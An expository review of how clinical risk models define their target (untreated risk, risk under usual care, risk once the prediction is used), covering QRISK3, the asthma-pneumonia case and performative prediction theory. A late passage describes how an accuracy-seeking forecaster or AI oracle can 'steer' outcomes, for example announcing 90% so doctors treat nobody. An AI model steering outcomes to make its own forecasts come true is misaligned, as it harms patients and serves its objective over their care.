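In data on 4 million people from the British database, the second solution had an average calibration error of about half a percentage point, and the Two-Component Model reduced it to a tenth of a point. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on measurements from a first visit whose timing is arbitrary. Good calibration against observed outcomes also doesn't prove that the predicted risks under other options are right.

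### Objections to imagining a world without treatment

"No treatment" is hard to define when patients receive many treatments, as Sperrin and colleagues themselves note in the 2021 commentary. A doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise, a different diet and giving up smoking, and defining a treatment-naive risk means considering every intervention in use. Withholding only the treatment under discussion, as van Geloven and colleagues propose, makes the definition clear, but the untreated risk then depends on how doctors use other treatments. A risk without statins estimated from 2010 records reflects how doctors treated high blood pressure in 2010. If they later treat it more intensively, the estimate goes out of date, just as a usual-care risk would.

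*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, a study of prostate cancer, points out that a treatment with no direct effect on the predicted outcome can still change its probability by changing how many patients die of something else first. A developer predicting risk without that treatment therefore has to decide how to handle deaths from other causes.

Another objection is that the imagined world without treatment may be one that nobody would choose. Some statisticians have argued that it is better to "stick to this world" than to rely on strong assumptions that cannot be tested with data. Van Geloven and colleagues reply that a model's intended use should determine what it predicts, and that developers should choose the question before considering how hard it is to answer. They suggest testing how much the predictions change if doubtful assumptions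 fail.

That reply is convincing for statins, because plenty of people decline them and want to know the risk of doing so, but it is less convincing for HIV. Dickerman and colleagues say that never treating is not clinically realistic, and they include it only as an extreme case. By the coefficients above, starting immediately looks 18 percentage points better than never starting, but only about 1 point better than waiting for the CD4 count to fall below 350. A patient choosing between starting now and starting later needs the second comparison, and using the untreated risk instead would exaggerate the benefit of starting now. Predicting one risk per option meets this objection, provided that a doctor would offer those options. The untreated risk then has no special status and should be included only when going without treatment is a real possibility.

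Some decisions don't require a prediction of risk without treatment. Sperrin and colleagues accept that people sometimes act because of a risk without trying to change it, as when a patient in palliative care and their family want to know what to expect. For decisions about treatment, they argue that causal prediction is worth attempting despite its difficulty, because doctors already use ordinary scores as if they were causal. They have heard of clinicians entering a lower body mass index into QRISK to show patients how losing weight would affect their cardiovascular risk, and they suspect that the practice is widespread.

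## The case for predicting risk under current practice

People also ask about the future when they have no treatment to choose. A 50-year-old woman who has just started dialysis may want to know how likely she is to be alive in ten years because she has to decide about her job and mortgage. She may receive a kidney in that time, and a useful answer allows for that chance. In the Dutch dialysis study, the ten-year risk of death at her age was about 43% with transplants allocated as usual. The estimate for a hypothetical future without transplants was around 60%, which would mislead her.

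The usual-care risk answers her question as long as hearing it does not change her treatment. Researchers who want separate risks for each treatment option accept this use. The 2024 preprint of *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, by van Geloven and colleagues, suggests limiting ordinary prediction models to purposes other than treatment decisions, such as psychological support and care planning, as one way to avoid harm. *Performance of prognostic models in critically ill cancer patients*, a review of intensive care scores, concludes that the scores may help doctors inform patients and their relatives because they can identify groups with a very high risk of death.

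### Planning and comparing hospitals

A manager planning beds and staff needs to know how many patients will need them if practice stays the same. The doctors treating those patients do not have to see the forecast, so it is unlikely to affect their decisions. The forecast can still become inaccurate if the manager responds to it by opening more intensive care beds, because more patients may then get treatment.

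Usual-care risks also allow fairer comparisons between hospitals whose patients differ. The standardised mortality ratio divides the deaths that occurred, O, by the deaths that a model predicted:

$$\text{SMR}=\frac{O}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted risk of patient i. In the invented example, a model built from the first hospital's records would predict 27 deaths at the second, where 30 patients died. The ratio is 30/27, or 1.11, and the excess comes entirely from the second hospital's way of choosing whom to treat, which is the sort of difference a comparison should detect.

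Untreated risks would make a poor benchmark for comparing hospitals. One hospital might mostly see a disease whose death rate is halved by treatment, while another mostly sees a disease with no effective treatment. If both give excellent care, the first would have half as many deaths as predicted without treatment, and the second would have as many as predicted. Usual-care risks already include the normal effect of treatment on each disease.

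A ratio of 1 means only that a hospital does as well as the hospitals in the data, which may all be mediocre. The ratio also depends on the model being right for each hospital's mix of patients. General intensive care scores underestimate how many cancer patients will die, according to the review of these patients, so a unit that admits many of them gets a higher ratio.

Such scores are more reliable for groups than for individuals. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* gives the example of 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 90%. On average 100 of them survive, which confirms the model, but the score could not identify them in advance.

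### Estimating the risk by counting

In the records used to develop a model, every patient's treatment followed the old policy $\pi_0$. The outcomes in those records are therefore the outcomes under $\pi_0$, and

$$P(Y^{\pi_0}=1\mid x)=P(Y=1\mid x).$$

Developers can estimate risk under current practice from how often the event happened among people with characteristics x, without knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others. In the invented example, a hospital that never recorded which patients had worsened could not estimate the untreated risk, but it could still count 27 deaths among its 100 patients. Counting would also work if doctors treated every patient who worsened.

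Developers can also use any predictor that improves the forecast. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) treats prediction and causal explanation as distinct tasks and lists the choice of variables among the ways their methods differ. The medication entry in PREDICT improves the forecast for people who will go on taking their tablets, although it misleads anyone thinking of stopping them.

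Predictions of risk under current practice are also straightforward to check against observed outcomes. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) developed their model on 7.89 million patients from 981 English general practices and tested it on 2.67 million patients from another 328. In the test group, the average predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%, a gap of 1.1 percentage points in both cases. The developers judged the calibration good because predicted and observed risks were close within each tenth of predicted risk, but readers can use the reported figures to decide whether the gap matters.

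Xu and colleagues' predictions of risk without statins were harder to test. For people who had started a statin, they had to calculate when disease would have appeared without it. They used the same 25% effect they had built into the model, so they could not tell from this test whether 25% was wrong. They got similar results among 463,017 people who never started a statin during the study, but doctors and patients had reasons for not starting, so those people may not represent everyone else.

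Estimating risk under current practice by counting outcomes still requires assumptions. The median follow-up in QRISK3's development data was 4.4 years, and only 2.1 million of the 7.9 million patients had ten years or more. Estimating a ten-year risk from these data assumes that people who moved away had the same risk as similar people who stayed, which can't be checked in the records. The developers also ended a person's follow-up at death from another cause, so the model estimates the risk of heart disease or stroke for someone who doesn't die of anything else first. For a frail patient of 84, that risk is higher than the chance of actually having either.

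### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Predicting risk under usual care becomes dangerous when doctors use the prediction to withhold the treatment that kept the risk low. The best-known example comes from American research on pneumonia. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die, including neural networks, logistic regression and a method that learns if-then rules. The predictions were meant to help doctors decide which patients had a high enough risk to be admitted to hospital and which could stay at home.

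One of the learned rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, and the computer scientist Rich Caruana explains the reason in slides from a talk (Caruana, 2017). Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, fewer of them died. Caruana's summary of another talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics have the lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

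Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of asthmatics die with intensive hospital care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that ignores treatment would correctly predict an 8% risk for asthmatics, lower than other patients' risk. If a hospital then sent its lowest-risk patients home, the asthmatics' risk would rise to 25%. They would do worse than the model predicted and, as van Geloven and colleagues stress, worse than before the model existed.

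The researchers avoided this outcome by choosing logistic regression. The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team considered them too risky for real patients. Nobody could see how a neural network reached its predictions, and since the rule-learning method had learned the asthma pattern, the network probably had too. Caruana points out that removing this pattern would not have been enough, because the network might contain others that nobody had noticed.

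Changing the target would not have fixed the model either. Usual-care risk was the wrong number for this decision, which depended on the risk of death at home. But if doctors admitted practically every asthmatic, the records would include too few asthmatics treated at home to estimate that risk. Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, since it would mean sending asthmatics with pneumonia home to see how many died.

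High predicted risks can also mislead doctors. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might withhold palliative radiotherapy from these patients, thinking they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients it would help most.

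### Statins and QRISK3

QRISK3 poses the same problem in a milder form. Its developers excluded 336,928 people who were already taking statins. Of the 7,889,803 who remained, 696,387 (8.8%) started a statin during follow-up, before any diagnosis of cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues reported these numbers but did not adjust the predicted risks for statin use that began during follow-up.

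Suppose a patient would have a 12% ten-year risk without statins, that statins lower risk by a quarter, and that 80% of people like her start one soon after the prediction. Her usual-care risk is

$$0.2\times 12\%+0.8\times 9\%=9.6\%.$$

The British guideline threshold for high risk is 10%, so her doctor may tell her that she does not need a statin. Her score is below that threshold only because most people like her take statins. If everyone in her position followed this advice, 12% of them would develop the disease.

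More generally, if a share s of the group gets a treatment that lowers risk by a proportion e, and the treated people are no sicker than the rest,

$$\text{usual-care risk}=\text{untreated risk}\times(1-s\,e).$$

The formula explains why the distortion is usually small for statins. Even if everyone started statins immediately, the score would be three quarters of the untreated risk. A patient scoring below 7.5% would therefore have an untreated risk below the 10% threshold, so statins could hide a high risk only in people who score between 7.5% and 10%. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that correcting for later statin use moved few people across the threshold. The distortion was larger with asthma and pneumonia because both s and e were large.

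Type 1 diabetes may be closer to the pneumonia case. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, advised doctors to offer statins to all patients over 40 with type 1 diabetes and not to use a risk score for them. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues disagreed about the score, writing that QRISK3 may identify patients with type 1 diabetes whose risk is under 10% and who may not want statins. But if doctors prescribe statins to most people in a group, a low risk under usual care is weak evidence that people in that group don't need them.

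### The prediction paradox

*Hari Seldon, QRISK3, and the prediction paradox* (Peek, Sperrin, Mamas and others, 2017) is a response to the QRISK3 paper. Its title refers to the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels whose forecasts about society hold only while the public does not know them.

Doctors who act on a usual-care risk can make it wrong in a similar way, and updating the model does not always help, because doctors may then change whom they treat. Suppose a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 25%. The 100 identical patients' risk in the old records is 27%, so doctors treat all of them and 20 die. The developers refit the model to the new records, and the prediction for the next 100 such patients falls to 20%. Doctors now treat nobody, and 40 die. The next refit predicts a risk of 40%, so doctors treat everyone again and 20 die.

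In 2019, two groups of researchers debated what to do when a model in use seems to deteriorate. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the resulting care work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. Patients whom doctors save because of a warning enter the new data as survivors, which weakens the link between the warning signs and death. Lenert and colleagues therefore doubted that refitting was always the best response, and recommended modelling the interventions along with the outcome and monitoring models closely once doctors use them.

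Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, replied that they agreed about the problem and the need for monitoring, but that including interventions in a model was not enough. In the invented example, simply adding treatment as a predictor would make the treatment look almost useless, although it halves the risk. They wanted explicit causal methods, with risk without treatment as the baseline for any model that alerts doctors to danger. They warned that high-risk patients will otherwise look low-risk because doctors treated similar patients in the past, and that the error grows when developers update a successful model.

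They also criticised updating in batches, because developers may not notice a decline in performance until long after it begins. They favoured combining continuous updating with causal methods. Without causal methods, continuous updating would make the hospital in the example switch more quickly between treating everyone and treating no one.

Sperrin and his co-authors have the better argument about treatment decisions. Given an untreated risk of 40%, the hospital would treat these patients every year, although developers could not re-estimate that risk from a year in which everyone was treated. For counselling, however, refitting the model is right. If better care has lowered the death rate from 27% to 20% and that care will continue, a patient who asks what to expect should be told 20%.

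Monitoring results are harder to interpret than either group's recommendation suggests. If a model predicts 27 deaths and 20 occur, the model may have been wrong from the start, or doctors may have saved seven people by acting on its predictions. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by withholding the predictions for a randomly chosen hold-out set of patients.

### Which practice, and when

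Van Geloven and colleagues argue that "current care" is often poorly defined, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for a particular person. QRISK3's data, for example, run from 1998 to 2015. The first QRISK model appeared in 2007, followed in 2008 by QRISK2, which the English health service adopted and NICE recommended. Doctors therefore prescribed statins without any QRISK score for the first nine years, while many had one in later years. The policy $\pi_0$ in QRISK3's data is thus partly the policy $\pi_f$ that resulted from using the earlier models.

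The developers updated QRISK2 every year, partly to reflect the falling incidence of cardiovascular disease. These updates suit a patient who wants a realistic forecast. But if wider statin use caused some of the fall, each update lowers the scores of people who would still be at high risk without statins.

A 2023 simulation study estimated how much earlier predictors can degrade the data for later ones. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reported the study's results on the specificity of two models, one predicting death and the other acute kidney injury. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

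| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses the mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses the kidney model, then develops a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The second result is a problem for defining current practice as a list of earlier versions of the same model, because a model for a different disease also changed the data. In Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the researchers called this a "model-eat-model world". These results are simulated and their ranges are wide, so the size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain.

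The old predictor can also make outcomes worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve a machine that adds oxygen to the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. When developers retrain the model on the next five years of data, the predicted survival of such patients falls further. The new prediction is accurate for usual care, but usual care now includes the old model's effect on who gets the machine.

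Developers can address much of the complaint about vagueness by stating the treatment policy and the period. For example, QRISK3's target could be stated as the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years for someone not taking a statin today, if English doctors start statins as they did between 1998 and 2015. Practice may still change, but readers can then judge whether it has changed too much for the prediction to apply.

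Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers who predict risk under current care describe how that care is defined. They propose adding a description of the prediction target to TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, and to PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging such models' quality and risk of bias. In a published response to TRIPOD+AI, van Amsterdam, Cinà, Didelez and others asked that developers of decision-support models report which treatments the model targets and how they expect treatment decisions to change. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues point out that a model can ignore treatment entirely and still satisfy the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing prediction models.

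A clear label also has to stop people from using the number to change treatment, which is harder. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a review of 12 models for a parasitic disease, says in one sentence that a trusted risk estimate lets doctors counsel the patient and agree on treatment. QRISK3's web calculator gives one number for both purposes. For a patient with a score of 22.5%, it shows that, of 100 people with the same risk factors, 23 are likely to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. This conveys a usual-care risk well, but the patient will probably then ask whether to take a statin. Even if the doctor doesn't change treatment, the patient may stop smoking after hearing the number.

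One defensible exception is using a usual-care risk to guide treatment after a trial has shown that doing so helps. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get access to the model, then compare patients' outcomes between the groups with and without it. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues accept that an ordinary prediction model may be enough when such a trial is cheap to run. A hospital might find, for instance, that patients do better when a high score prompts a senior doctor to visit. The trial would justify using the score in that way, but it would not show what any of those patients' risk would be without treatment.

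## The case for predicting risk once the prediction is used

A published risk prediction should be accurate in the world where people have read it. Developers usually build prediction models for doctors to see, and a patient who hears that her risk is 27% will take the number as a statement about her own future. That future includes whatever she and her doctors do after hearing the number. A usual-care risk leaves out those actions because it describes patients whose doctors never see the prediction.

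Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this argument about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Heitzig objects to keeping an oracle's influence out of its forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. That premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast describes a different situation from the one the reader is in. Heitzig also sees no need to remove the influence, because people consult forecasts to act on them.

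Predicting risk once the prediction is used is circular, because the right number depends on how people respond, and their response depends on the number they hear. There may be no number that is still correct once published.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the fixed-point reply

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, necessarily making the forecast invalid. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

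Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with a paper about prices. Herbert Simon replied the same year with one about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which can change events, and asked when a public prediction would come true despite its effects.

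Their answer uses the reaction function. For a medical risk, let r(p) be the risk that follows when doctors and patients hear the number p. A self-consistent prediction is a number p* with

$$r(p^*)=p^*.$$

If r is continuous, meaning that the resulting risk never jumps when the announced risk changes slightly, then there is always an announced risk p that equals the resulting risk r(p). The gap r(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1, because a risk must lie between 0 and 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and announcing that p gives a correct prediction. For several quantities that affect one another, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

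The proof holds even if people respond unreasonably or strongly to a forecast, and it covers forecasts that tend to defeat themselves. Grunberg later summarised the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) as showing that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

A self-consistent forecast is one that stays correct after people respond to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find one, forecasters would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe them. If people only half believe a forecast, they respond differently and a different number becomes self-consistent. This objection suggests that making a forecast public adds a serious difficulty, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the major difficulties of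 social prediction are those of private prediction.

A prediction that is correct once it is used may also fail to exist in more realistic settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied public predictions in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data, there could be no statistically correct prediction, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

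### Two reactions to the same forecast

The 100 patients from the earlier example have a 40% risk of death without treatment and 20% with it. Suppose doctors now decide whom to treat from the announced number p alone, and no longer look at who has worsened. If they treat a randomly chosen share s of the patients, the group's risk is 0.40 − 0.20s.

Under rule A, doctors treat more patients when the announced risk is higher. They treat a share 2p, and everyone once p reaches 50%. Up to that point the reaction function is

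$$r(p)=0.40-0.20\times 2p=0.40-0.40p.$$

Setting r(p) equal to p gives 1.4p = 0.40, so p is about 28.6%. Doctors who are told this risk treat 57 of the 100 patients. About 11 of those 57 die, as do about 17 of the 43 untreated patients, so the announced risk is correct. It is the only correct forecast, because announcing a lower risk leads to more deaths than forecast and announcing a higher one leads to fewer.

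Under rule B, doctors treat everyone if p is at most 30% and nobody if it is higher. They might do this if the treatment were scarce and they wanted to save it for patients with good prospects, as with the oxygenating machine in the earlier intensive care example. This reaction function jumps at 30%, so the proof does not apply, but the function still has two self-consistent numbers.

| Rule | Number announced | Patients treated | Deaths |
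|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.6% | 57 | about 29 |
| B | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 40 |

Under rule B, forecasts of 40% and 20% would both be true if announced, but 20 more patients die if the forecaster announces 40%. Requiring a forecast to be true once published therefore doesn't determine which number to give, and whoever chooses the number is also deciding how many patients live.

A continuous reaction can also have more than one self-consistent prediction. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Because confidence attracts money and effort, 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced. The 80% answer is unstable, however. If the oracle started slightly below 80% and kept correcting its answer to match the result, its answers would fall to 10%, and if it started slightly above, they would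 rise to 90%. Heitzig concludes that choosing among such answers is an act, which is a problem for anyone designing an AI that is supposed only to predict.

### Stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the fixed-point idea to real prediction models, which are fitted to data and give different numbers to different people. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

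In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights it gives to age and blood pressure. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts for a person with data z. A model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

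In words, developers who collect data while the model is in use and then refit it get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{PO}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here θ appears in both the distribution and the loss, so each candidate model is scored on the outcomes that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this average loss the performative risk.

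For the 100 patients, the model is a single number p. If the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival), the best fit to any set of outcomes is the death rate. A performatively stable p is therefore the same thing as a self-consistent one, which is 28.6% under rule A. The optimal p is different. For p up to 50%, the average loss is

$$r(p)(1-p)^2+\bigl(1-r(p)\bigr)p^2=0.40-1.2p+1.8p^2,$$

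which is smallest at p = 33.3%. Doctors who hear that number treat 67 patients, and only 26.7% of the group die. The optimal forecast is thus wrong by almost seven percentage points, yet its average loss is 0.200, compared with 0.204 for the self-consistent forecast. The exaggeration gets more patients treated, which makes death rarer and the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or predicting well under existing conditions, from steering, or changing conditions to make prediction easier. Steering happens to save lives under rule A, but under a different rule it could just as easily lead to more deaths. Suppose treatment lowered the risk from 90% to 60%, and doctors treated everyone if the announced risk was 75% or lower and nobody if it was higher. Both 60% and 90% would be self-consistent, but the average loss would be 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A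 forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore announce 90%, and doctors would treat nobody.

Anyone who wants published forecasts to be true should therefore aim for stability. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if predictions affect outcomes only weakly and the loss has a suitable shape. In other cases, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

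Stability is also easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that developers can confirm that a model is stable from the data that arise under that model alone. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know what would happen under every other model they might have used.

### When retraining reaches a stable model

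Developers often respond to a model's declining accuracy by refitting it to recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this routine leads to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters move away from the best fit. Its slope must change by at most β per unit of change in the data or parameters. Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive:

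$$W_1\bigl(D(\theta),D(\theta')\bigr)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2,$$

where W₁ measures how far one distribution is from another. A small ε means that similar models lead to similar outcomes. Retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Rule A meets the condition. For squared loss, γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be below 1. Raising the announced risk by ten points lowers the death rate by at most four points, so ε is 0.4. If the developers first announce a risk of 10%, the death rate is 36%. They announce 36% next, then 25.6%, 29.8%, 28.1% and 28.8%, and the announcements approach 28.6%.

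Under a more abrupt version of rule A, a correct public forecast exists, but refitting does not lead to it. Suppose doctors treat nobody when the announced risk is 20% or less and everyone when it is 35% or more, with the share rising evenly in between. The self-consistent number is still 28.6%, but ε is now about 1.33. Developers who start at 28% go on to announce 29.3%, 27.6% and 29.9%, each further from 28.6% than the last, and end up alternating between 20% and 40%.

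Sharp treatment thresholds are worse because they can leave no self-consistent prediction. The hospital described earlier treated patients only when their predicted risk exceeded 25%. Any prediction up to 25% leads to a 40% death rate and any higher prediction leads to 20%, so no prediction matches the death rate that follows it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider such jumps in risk common in practice, since doctors intervene when a patient's probability of disease passes a fixed threshold. The jump may be less sharp in a large health system, because not every doctor follows the same threshold.

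Randomising the forecast avoids this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly people react, if they may choose among several predictions at random. The method makes a series of forecasts and observes the outcome of each. Before each new forecast, an algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those made at similar predictions, and looks for a prediction at which the weighted errors cancel out. The final predictor picks one of the rules used in earlier rounds at random. The proof still requires continuity, but only in the weights, which the forecaster controls, not in people's reactions.

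At the hospital with the 25% threshold, the forecaster could announce 25% for a random quarter of the patients and 25.1% for the rest. Doctors would treat only the patients with the higher number, so chance would decide who gets treatment. The death rate would be 40% in the untreated quarter and 20% among the others, or 25% overall. An auditor who rounded the forecasts to whole percentages would find perfect calibration, although checking the two groups separately would show that both forecasts were badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so it allows this, even though the forecasts hardly seem truthful for any of these patients.

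Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, a forecast of 50% or less makes the event's probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and a forecast above 50% makes it one point lower. No single forecast is correct, but choosing at random between two forecasts, 50% and a slightly higher number, is calibrated. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Announcing 0% would make the probability 1% and reduce the error to 0.01.

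Each attempt to find a stable model also takes time, because developers must deploy a model to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo's method reduces the number of attempts. With a convex loss, it finds a stable mixture of models after roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small. If predictions affect outcomes weakly enough, averaging the parameters in the mixture gives a single stable model. If the effects are stronger, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that always works.

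These results suit a website that updates its model every week better than medicine. A risk model with 20 parameters could need dozens of deployments, and each would take ten years to evaluate if the model predicts a ten-year outcome. The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each new model as if it were the first. Doctors who have seen several wrong forecasts may stop believing the next one, which changes the reaction function that the developers are trying to learn.

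Developers could avoid this trial and error by calculating the self-consistent number directly, as was possible for rule A. But that calculation used the 40% risk without treatment and the 20% risk with it. Developers generally need the same causal estimates as prediction under interventions, plus a model of how people will react, to predict the risk in use before deployment.

### Refitting a model that doctors already use

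Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, examine what happens when developers ignore all this and simply refit. Suppose a score ρ₀ estimates the risk for patients with characteristics x before any score is in use. Doctors start using it, and developers then fit a replacement, ρ₁, to the new outcomes. The replacement estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\rho_0)\bigr],$$

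the risk for such patients when doctors have seen ρ₀. The hospital then removes ρ₀ and shows doctors ρ₁. The new score is correct for a situation that ended when the hospital introduced it.

In one of their examples, a drug increases the risk of emergency admission to hospital. The first score captures this, so doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. The developers then fit a new score using the drugs patients were taking before the doctors intervened and the admissions that followed. Many patients recorded as taking the drug had since stopped, so the new score understates the drug's danger. If doctors rely on it, they may leave the next patients on the drug.

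Liley and colleagues also analyse repeated refitting. They assume that doctors intervene more when the score is higher and that intervention lowers risk. The reaction function then slopes downwards, and each kind of patient has exactly one self-consistent score. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, refitting normally ends up alternating between two values. If the slope is gentle enough throughout the relevant range, refitting converges on a score that correctly predicts the risk after doctors have acted on it. Rule B can have two self-consistent scores because its doctors withhold treatment when the announced risk is high.

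Improving the fitting method does not guarantee better results in use. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new method would predict more accurately if nobody intervened, but the score's observed accuracy falls after an update. A hospital that saw this might reject the better method.

Convergence also doesn't ensure good care. Liley and colleagues take the real goal to be the fewest bad outcomes for a fixed cost of intervention, and they show that the score reached by refitting may not achieve it. At Rule A's self-consistent number, for example, doctors treat 57 patients and almost 29 die. Under usual care they treated only 50, yet fewer died (27), because they concentrated on those who had worsened.

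Refitting biases an estimate of what would happen without score-guided intervention. If the target is risk once the score is in use, the estimate is correct only if successive refits have converged. Liley and colleagues accept refitting when a score does not influence treatment, or when developers care only about its accuracy and the conditions for convergence hold. Otherwise, they suggest modelling the interventions explicitly, withholding the score from a hold-out set of patients, or choosing the interventions directly.

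Another option is to keep the old score, ρ₀, and use the new one, ρ₁, alongside it. Doctors would act on ρ₀ first and then use ρ₁ to decide what more to do. The new score would be correct when doctors read it, since it estimates the risk that remains after they have acted on the old one. In a simplified model, repeatedly adding scores in this way brings everyone to nearly the same risk if doctors' responses are gradual enough. That may be undesirable, or cost more than the hospital can afford.

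### True forecasts, bad outcomes and treatment choices

A forecast can be self-consistent even when care is terrible. Under rule B, a forecast of 40% is correct for a hospital that treats nobody, and refitting the model each year would give the same number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that arise under such a model never contradict it.

Some forecasts are useful because people act on them in ways that make them false. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low chance. Suppose a pupil has a 60% chance without help and an 85% chance with it, and the school helps anyone whose predicted chance is below 70%. A forecast of 60% turns out too low because the school then helps the pupil, while a forecast of 85% turns out too high because the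 school doesn't. No forecast matches the chance that results from announcing it, but 60% is clearly better than 85% because it gets the pupil the help that the system exists to provide.

A self-consistent prediction is also a poor guide to choosing a treatment. Like a usual-care risk, it averages over treated and untreated patients instead of giving a risk for each option. It also depends on an assumption about what doctors will decide, so using it to make that decision is circular.

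A forecaster could answer the complaint about outcomes by announcing whichever self-consistent number leads to the fewest deaths. Under rule B that would be 20%, which is true and saves everyone who can be saved. Developers could also replace the accuracy loss with one that rewards good outcomes, an option Perdomo mentions. Both approaches require judging which outcomes are good, and the second no longer requires the forecast to be true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi is dissatisfied both with welcoming a forecast's influence, which may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility, and with trying to cancel it, which may sacrifice real benefits.

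The case for predicting risk once the prediction is used is strongest when the forecaster cannot give people a separate number for each option, or when people respond to the prediction by changing more than the treatment under discussion. A navigation service that tells thousands of people leaving a concert that the drive will take 20 minutes should allow for the traffic its announcement will cause. A medical forecast meant to help a patient plan her life should allow for any habits she changes because of it.

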